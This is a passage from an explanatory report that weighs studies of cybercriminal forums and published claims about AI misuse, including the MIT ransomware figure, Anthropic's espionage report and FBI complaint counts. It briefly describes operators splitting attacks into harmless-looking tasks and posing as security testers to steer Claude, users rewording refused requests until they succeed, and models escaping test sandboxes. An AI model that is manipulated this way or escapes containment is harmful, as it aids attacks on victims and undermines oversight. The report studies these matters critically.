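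Dupont and colleagues rated 52 of the threads (31.9%) as highly expert. A thread received this rating if its members showed mastery of AI methods and the underlying software and hardware, and seemed able to design and deploy new solutions. The rating therefore measures how well people talked about AI, not whether they were skilled hackers or had used AI successfully in a crime.

### Where the studies agree and differ

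Both teams found that members preferred mainstream models to Dark AI, saw more promise in fraud than in malware, and doubted many of the claims made for AI. Sundriyal and colleagues' data from Dread support the preference for mainstream models, with 968 matches for general-purpose models and 109 for criminal ones such as WormGPT. Some of the 968 may be news or complaints, but the gap is wide.

The studies give different impressions of forum users' expertise. Dupont and colleagues describe a core of innovators who discuss agents, hosting and custom models, while Hughes, Collier and Thomas describe people trying to earn a few hundred dollars from spam. But the second team did not rate the expertise shown in its threads, so it has no figure to compare with Dupont and colleagues' 31.9%.

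The studies drew on different forums, which probably explains part of the contrast. XSS and Exploit.in, which vet their members, supplied 73 of the 163 threads (45%) that Dupont's team studied. CrimeBB has only open forums, including some devoted to search-engine spam, cheating in video games and passive income. Dupont's team included one large marketing forum, BlackHatWorld, but it was not among the team's five biggest sources and could have supplied at most nine threads.

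The two teams' rules for selecting threads have a similar effect. Dupont and colleagues searched for discussions of AI and its "malicious uses", a search that would miss many threads about filling a blog with chatbot articles. They also removed automated cryptocurrency trading schemes and lists of free tools, both of which probably attract beginners. The other team's broad word search kept such threads.

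Because both the forums and the rules differ, the published results don't show how much each one matters. A breakdown of the expertise ratings by forum would help. If XSS and Exploit.in had far more expert threads than BreachForums or Dread under the same rules, the choice of forums would be the more likely explanation.

Each team reports limits that the other's data only partly address. Hughes, Collier and Thomas could not see invitation-only groups or people who talk only in private, and they add that members may be moving to Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Their conclusions also rest heavily on their own reading of the posts, which they suggest checking with interviews. The other study includes vetted forums, which cover some of the closed groups, but none of its threads came from private messages or chat channels, and some of the contributors may have been security analysts posing as criminals.

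### Does silence mean that AI is not helping?

Much of the case that AI has not transformed cybercrime rests on what forum members did not write. Hughes, Collier and Thomas accept that some people may have found good methods and kept quiet, but they argue that a really useful method would have led to tools for sale, guides and tutorials, as earlier innovations did. Sellers would want to advertise it, and anyone who could demonstrate it would win respect. Members did discuss AI's effects at length where it changed a business, as with search-engine spam.

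Dupont and colleagues warn, conversely, that skilled members may keep their best methods private to stay ahead of competitors and avoid attracting the police. Similarly, a member quoted in the other study wrote that the few who succeed with AI-generated influencers would never want to draw attention to their work.

The disagreement is about how likely silence would be if AI were helping. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that AI is or is not giving hackers a large advantage, and that without such an advantage there is a 95% chance of finding no trade in AI hacking methods:

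| If AI were giving a large advantage | Chance of silence | Reader's belief in the advantage after finding silence |
|---|---|---|
| Most users would share or sell their methods | 20% | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95) = 17% |
| Most users would hide them | 70% | 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) = 42% |

In the first case the silence is strong evidence against the advantage. In the second it barely changes the reader's mind.

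How much criminals would share on forums depends on the kind of advantage AI gives them. A packaged tool that lets beginners break into networks is most profitable when thousands of people buy it, and a seller can't reach that many buyers in secret. The absence of such a tool from open forums is therefore good evidence that none was in wide use. A method that helps five experienced people attack companies is worth more if they keep it to themselves, so its absence from the forums is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

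AI also differs from earlier innovations because legitimate companies already sell it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found forum members asking for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a person, and others telling them to use mainstream companies' agents. People could therefore use AI heavily without creating a market for specialised criminal tools. They would still need accounts, and the researchers found an active trade in those.

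Forum members often give away a script for free once it has lost most of its value. So if skilled offenders were hiding good AI methods in 2025, some of those methods should appear in public guides a year or two later. Researchers could look for guides from 2026 and 2027 that describe techniques people had already been using for some time. If none appear, secrecy becomes a less convincing explanation for the lack of forum discussion about such methods.

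Other evidence could settle the question sooner:

- **Private chats.** Leaked messages from skilled groups could reveal routine use of AI that public threads lack.
- **AI companies' records.** Investigators could check whether accounts tied to serious attacks used methods that no forum guide described.
- **Seized computers.** Saved prompts and code could show whether the suspect used AI for the attack itself or only for routine work.
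- **Advertisements.** In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. A steep rise would suggest a move from experiment to industry, although, as Dupont says, advertising is not adoption.
- **Fraud volumes.** Dupont also proposes watching scam reports, intercepted phishing messages and the creation of new accounts. Large, well-coordinated increases would deserve investigation, but they would not identify AI as the cause.

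Private chats and company records would be the most useful evidence, because they can show what offenders do without an audience. Until researchers have compared them with forum posts, a lack of evidence in those posts justifies a conclusion about cheap, widely shared tools on open forums, but it does not rule out large gains from AI among small, skilled groups.

### Forum evidence from 2026

By the middle of 2026, forum members were saying somewhat more about their use of AI. In their revised paper, Hughes, Collier and Thomas report that members began to adopt Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as the legal software industry. They used it mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. The tools still helped mainly people who were already skilled, and complaints that AI-written projects were hard to maintain became much more common.

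Forum members did not report getting rich. In a typical post, a member announced finished AI-assisted software and complained that nobody would pay for it. Freelance coding work was becoming scarce and prices were falling. In one discussion of personal finances, members mentioned supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs.

Markets for other services grew, including removing the watermarks that AI companies add to images. Some members sold fake access to Claude. Members also requested and advertised AI "skills", which could mean either a person's expertise or the reusable instructions that some AI agents load. They talked more about phone farms, which are racks of real phones that make automated accounts look like separate people. They still discussed jailbreaks, but these had become more elaborate, and one switched between two companies' models mid-task.

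This update has a weaker basis than the original study. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of them picked by a language model. They also drew 200 threads in two other ways, but these added only 27 new threads. Random draws from the whole collection would almost never overlap so much with the model's selection, and the paper does not explain the overlap. The original sample included 600 random threads, which revealed common uses of AI that the model's selection had missed. The update has no comparable check, so it may exaggerate the importance of coding.

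A separate count of product names also shows threads that mention Claude increasing rapidly in early 2026, so the rise of Claude does not depend on that selection alone. The collection also grew, from 97,895 to 175,290 threads. If all the new threads came from the seven added months, those months produced about four-fifths as many threads as the previous three years. But the archive may also have gained new forums or older posts, so the total is not a reliable measure of growing interest.

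The security company Sophos reports something similar from its own monitoring in *AI in the underground*. Its researchers say they have seen more offers to hire or partner with AI specialists since 1 January 2026. Several accounts known for recruiting programmers and social engineers were now advertising for prompt engineers, people who are good at instructing AI models. The report is a useful lead, but it gives no counts, earlier rate or list of forums, so it does not measure growth. Sophos also sells protection against cybercrime.

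Even if the job offers are genuine, they could support either side. They are the kind of visible trade that Hughes, Collier and Thomas expected a useful technology to produce, but they also suggest that many offenders could not get what they wanted from AI on their own. Such offers also predate 2026. Dupont and colleagues found that a member had offered $120 an hour in May 2025 for help setting up an AI model.

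Sophos also describes several products advertised in the spring of 2026. One, Leak Bazaar, supposedly uses machine learning to sort stolen company files so buyers can purchase only the parts they want. Another seller offered a version of Cobalt Strike, a program for controlling hacked computers, that connects to Claude. Sophos thinks such additions mainly offer convenience and automation, not new methods of attack. It also found that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, but notes that some may be testing the technology without joining forum discussions.

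### Conclusions that depend on the models of 2025

Some of these findings describe the AI models members could use at the time. In March 2025 a BreachForums member wrote that AI-generated code was full of mistakes and not ready for "proper hacking", but that this could soon change. In June another claimed that a model running on a home computer had less than 1% of the power of a commercial one. These posts are evidence of what members thought in 2025, but they are not a good guide to what newer models can do.

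On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly. The model could find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help, about as well as highly skilled researchers. According to Sophos, established forum members reacted with scepticism and speculation. They had not been able to use the model, so their doubts are a poor measure of its ability.

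The following conclusions should therefore carry a date:

- AI-written malware was usually poor, and AI could not handle complex attacks (2025 models).
- Models that people ran at home were too weak for serious work (2025 models).
- Offenders were still at the stage of experimental curiosity (first half of 2025).
- Most public jailbreaks lasted a week or less (from late 2024, and dependent on each company's safeguards).

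The finding that AI helps skilled people more than beginners has lasted longer, since it reappears in posts up to July 2026. It could still change if agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, the skill beginners lack. The findings about falling profits depend less on the quality of the models. If everyone can produce a thousand articles or fake profiles, a better model may only increase competition.

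Both papers also offer opinions about AI escaping human control, but posts by fraudsters and hackers are not evidence on that question. Hughes, Collier and Thomas write that such scenarios seem to be science fiction. They acknowledge that some models had already escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing, but add that publicly available models had not shown this ability. Dupont and colleagues call the possibility of machines taking control hypothetical and "decidedly dystopian". Mythos Preview also shows how quickly an ability that offenders had dismissed can appear in a model they don't have.

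Forecasts should also be kept separate from the data. Dupont told Help Net Security that scammers would probably benefit from AI sooner than malware writers, but called this assessment very uncertain. Hughes, Collier and Thomas suggest that AI's greatest effect on cybercrime could come from job losses that push skilled developers into it. The posts they studied show members worrying about work, but they did not identify anyone who turned to crime after losing a job.

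Their main advice to governments and companies is "don't panic", a policy judgement based largely on open forums and on posts up to July 2026.

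## Testing published claims about AI misuse

The forum researchers' advice not to panic competes with claims that AI drives most ransomware, or that it has run an espionage campaign almost by itself. Readers can test any such claim by asking six questions:

1. **What did they count?** Attacks, complaints, accounts, posts and groups are different things, and a headline often swaps one for another.
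2. **Out of what total?** A percentage needs a stated whole, and a rise needs a comparable earlier period.
3. **How did they establish that AI was involved?** A provider's logs are much stronger evidence than a victim's suspicion or an attacker's reputation.
4. **Who chose the cases?** A random sample can show how common something is, but a striking example can't.
5. **Who gains from the conclusion?** A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to want better evidence.
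6. **Can anyone else check it?** Another team should be able to obtain the data, or at least repeat the method.

A claim can be true even if some of these questions have no answer. The reader can tell from the unanswered questions which part of the claim they would have to take on trust.

### The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI

Ransomware locks files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks (80.83%) to groups that used AI. The summary of this working paper, from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, made the stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025), an article on a security news site, stated that AI had powered all 2,272 attacks.

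A later table in the paper, which lists attacks by ten groups, shows where the percentage comes from:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-driven |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
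| **Total** | **2,811** | **2,272** |

Both totals match the paper's. The 2,811 "recorded" attacks therefore seem to be the 2024 attacks of ten groups rather than all ransomware attacks, although the paper says in places that they span two years. Play and Medusa account for the remaining 19%. The table's heading labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the AI-associated share 100%.

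Siegel and colleagues decided that a group used AI and then counted all of its attacks as involving AI, without examining each one. This would be a mistake even if they were right about every group, because LockBit and others rent their software to many separate attackers, who work in different ways.

The evidence about the groups is also thin. For Akira, the paper cites a web page that described the group as "poised" to use AI in 2025, which can't support a count for 2024. For FunkSec, it cites research by the security company Check Point whose title does describe the group as AI-powered, but FunkSec carried out only 2.6% of the attacks. Elsewhere, the paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

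Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and the paper recommends AI-powered risk management. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). The school also removed references to the paper from Church's article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it.

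The second point is fair, but the paper did not provide that measurement, and its 80% figure is not fit to cite. The paper's failure does not show that ransomware groups avoid AI. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, but that is weak evidence that they avoid it, because victims can't see how the attacker wrote the program.

### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

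In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to the report, a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. The operators split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few key decisions.

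Dupont and colleagues call this analysis thorough and offer it as a more rigorous alternative to the MIT paper. They note that it also covers failures, in which the chatbot's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) hindered the attackers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas are more sceptical. They point out that the group used AI to run common open-source tools at greater scale, not to invent new methods, and cite a rebuttal suggesting that many attempts failed. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and that AI and security companies generally don't release the data behind their reports.

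These judgements can be reconciled, because Dupont and colleagues praise the detail of the account, while Hughes, Collier and Thomas doubt its wider importance and criticise the lack of open data. Neither team re-examined the evidence, and both discuss the report only briefly.

On the third question, Anthropic's evidence is far better than MIT's. The company could see the instructions its customers typed and the actions its model took, so it did not have to guess whether AI was involved. Its claim that China was behind the campaign is harder to assess, because a username or a payment seldom proves who someone works for.

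The 80–90% figure is much weaker, because it is unclear what it is a percentage of. Suppose a person makes 20 decisions and starts an ordinary script that sends 10,000 requests to a network. The script has performed 99.8% of the actions, although it contains no AI and the person did all the thinking. Measuring the share of working hours, or of decisions that needed skill, would give a very different result.

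Anthropic also chose which case to publish. The report embarrassed the company by showing that its safeguards had failed, but it also advertised Claude's capabilities. Outsiders could not check the report, since Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. An independent auditor with access to the logs could have confirmed the main facts without exposing anyone.

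The report is good evidence that one capable group used an AI agent for much of a real campaign, but it can't show how many other groups did the same. Doubts about how often the attempts failed apply only to the model available in 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes.

### The FBI's 22,364 complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) links 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI. The report defines a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not the offender used AI.

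A complaint could mention AI because a scammer cloned a relative's voice, because the victim suspects a chatbot wrote the messages, or because a fake fund promised profits from a nonexistent AI trading program. The FBI's tables do not separate complaints in which scammers used AI from those in which they only claimed to offer it. This could greatly affect the total reported losses, since investment scams account for $632 million (71%) of the losses but only 4,356 of the complaints.

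Some accounts make the figure sound firmer than it is. Sundriyal and colleagues, for example, describe over 22,000 complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud", but some of these are about other crimes, including 1,764 about extortion, 763 about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to 13,496, which leaves about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints without a listed type.

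Other accounts treat the number as a minimum, including SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*, which calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI encourages this reading by comparing the $632 million with more than $8 billion in total investment fraud and inferring that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because most complaints would also not mention AI if most investment scammers didn't use it. The number also includes mistaken suspicions of AI and scams that used AI as bait, so it can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum.

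beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) repeats an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The group estimated total losses at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times what victims reported to the FBI. It seems to have applied the same factor to the $893 million reported in AI-related complaints, which gives $6.3 billion. This allows for victims who never complain to the FBI, but it also multiplies the error from counting complaints that only mentioned AI.

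The figure also cannot show growth. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), this was the first edition of the report with a section on AI, and the FBI's table for victims aged 60 and over marks the category as not captured in 2023 or 2024. A higher number for 2026 could mean that AI crime increased, or only that more people had heard of voice cloning.

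The FBI has no product to sell, and its count is useful as long as it is described as the share of complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI, which was 2.2% in 2025. Outside researchers can't read the complaints, but the FBI could have two people read a random sample of 300 and record whether AI was the offender's tool, the bait or only the victim's guess.

### The study of "100 million posts"

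Researchers who doubt the threat can also benefit from loose numbers. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas as having "analysed a dataset of 100 million posts". The team did run its keyword search on the whole CrimeBB archive, which contains more than 100 million posts, but most of those posts had nothing to do with AI, and many were written years before ChatGPT existed.

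The original study narrowed the archive in stages:

| Stage | Material |
|---|---|
| Archive searched | More than 100 million posts |
| Matched a search word | 808,526 threads |
| Begun since November 2022 and analysed by computer | 97,895 threads |
| Main sample read and coded by researchers | 3,203 threads |

The first row counts posts and the others count threads, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of the archive that the team analysed.

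The larger number matters because the study's best-known findings are about what the researchers did not see. A search can only select posts, and a person still has to read them to learn whether AI helped anyone, so finding no sign of something in 100 million posts is less conclusive than it sounds. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the 97,895 threads, or about 98, described a successful AI attack. If the 600 threads chosen without the language model were a simple random sample, the chance of their including at least one of the 98 would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, about 45%. The chance of missing all 98 was lower in practice, because the team also read the threads picked by the model, and one coder read more than 20,000 further discussions.

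The headline also describes a broader group than the study covered. Hughes, Collier and Thomas write that they studied the cybercrime underground, not organised crime groups or states, so "cybercriminals" includes people they did not try to observe. A university has an interest in a large number and a simple headline, although this headline also made the threat sound smaller than security companies' headlines do.

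Any academic who licenses the archive can check this study, unlike the FBI's count or Anthropic's report. The 100 million figure is accurate for the size of the archive but misleading as a measure of how much was analysed. The researchers searched an archive of more than 100 million posts, analysed 97,895 matching threads by computer and closely read 3,203 of them. This correction does not overturn the findings, but it makes the silence less conclusive.

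### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

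The clearest numbers come from Japan's privacy regulator, which received 830 notices of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, November 2026, *Double Trouble*). The daily rate rose more than sevenfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

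Each claim has different gaps when checked against the six questions. The NCSC's "marked rise" is an expert judgement, and readers would need its counts to know how large the rise was. The Japanese figure counts reports of breaches rather than attacks, so one break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients could produce hundreds of reports. It also covers 16 busy days, which may not be typical of the whole autumn. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but that is weaker evidence than an attacker's prompts would be. The FBI's warning covers campaigns serious enough to warrant alerting the public, so it can't show what share of all attacks use AI.

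Still, agencies in three countries described a similar change within a few weeks, and none of them was selling a security product. They may have relied partly on the same companies' data, so their accounts may not be fully independent. There is good evidence that attacks increased. AI probably contributed, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

Attacks could rise this much even though forum studies had found so little. One explanation is that forum studies measure what people discuss, while regulators record what happens to victims. Suppose 50 forum members each attempt four break-ins a month, or 200 in total. If AI agents let each of them attempt 40, defenders will see 2,000 attempts. The forum would still have the same 50 members, who may post no more than before and have less reason to ask for help.

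The supplies attackers need may not look like AI hacking either. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found a trade in resold chatbot accounts, which fits the NCSC's description of how attackers got access. A researcher who searched only for AI malware or Dark AI would have missed this trade.

More importantly, the forum studies end too early to test the reports. Dupont and colleagues' threads stop in July 2025, the original Cambridge sample on 10 December 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026. Even the threads added in the revised Cambridge paper stop in July 2026, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. Nobody has yet shown that forum talk stayed the same during the autumn, so there is no established discrepancy between the forums and the reports to explain.

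The attackers may also be different people. States often target critical infrastructure, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas left states and organised crime out of their study. If such groups caused much of the rise, even later data from open forums might show little of it.

The reports therefore do not contradict what the forum studies observed, because they describe a later period and perhaps other offenders. Like the forum studies, the NCSC found familiar methods rather than new ones. But the reports make it unsafe to treat some of the older conclusions as current. In 2025 forum members thought that models they could run themselves were too weak for serious work, but by autumn 2026 attackers were using cheap open models on a scale that worried the NCSC. "Don't panic" no longer holds if it is read as a forecast that attacks would stay level.

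Posts from September 2026 onwards will provide a better test. Hughes, Collier and Thomas would expect to see guides and tools for sale. If these appear during the winter, forums will have recorded the change after a short delay. If attacks stay high and nothing appears on the forums, researchers will have good reason to doubt that open forums can reveal this kind of misuse at all.

### What company, police and forum evidence can each show

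Much of the disagreement in these cases comes from comparing records of different things:

| | AI company records | Police and victim records | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears in them | Customers whose misuse the company detects | Suspects whom police find, and victims who complain | Members who post |
| What they show best | Prompts, answers, refusals and the order of events | Identities, losses and seized evidence | Prices, advice, complaints and reasons for not using AI |
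| What they miss | Other companies' models, and what happens after the model answers | Most offenders, and AI use that victims can't see | Silent users and private work |
| Why a count can rise without more misuse | Better detection | Greater public awareness or more policing | More posting overall |
| Outside checking | Seldom possible | Sometimes possible through court files | Possible where researchers share an archive |

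AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned can reveal people who never post anywhere. A company can see a user ask for help with a phishing page, receive a refusal, reword the request and succeed on the fifth attempt. It can also see how quickly an AI agent works and when it fails. Forum researchers rely on what members choose to tell one another, and someone who boasts about an attack will probably leave out the failed attempts.

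Companies can see only their own products, however. If an offender moves from Claude to a free model on a home computer, Anthropic's records show only an inactive account, just as they would if the offender had given up crime. Forum threads can reveal the move, because members recommend models to one another and complain about bans. They also show what a resold account costs, which sellers cheat their customers, and why some offenders don't bother with AI. A company can't learn that last point from its list of banned accounts, because people who decided against using a chatbot aren't on it.

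Ban counts need particular care because they depend on how much misuse a company detects as well as how much occurs. Suppose 1,000 accounts break a company's rules each month, and the company detects and bans 20% of them, or 200. If better software raises detection to 40%, bans double to 400 although misuse hasn't changed. A banned user may also buy another account the same day and be banned again, so the number of banned accounts can greatly exceed the number of people. A company could make its reports more useful by publishing the total number of active accounts, its detection method and any changes to that method. It could also have reviewers read a random sample of accounts that its software did not flag, to estimate how much misuse the software misses.

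Police can sometimes connect what a suspect said on a forum with what the AI did and whether a victim lost anything, because a seized laptop may hold the suspect's prompts, forum login and stolen files. Such cases are rare, and they often become public years after the offence, when the model involved is out of date.

Researchers could learn more by comparing different records around a single event. For example, when an AI company shuts down a network of resold accounts, it could publish the date. Forum researchers could then look for customer complaints and a jump in the price of replacement accounts, while police and regulators could check whether reported attacks fell in the following weeks. If all three changed together, they would be much stronger evidence of a link between AI access and crime than any one of them alone. If only the price changed, offenders had probably found another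 model.
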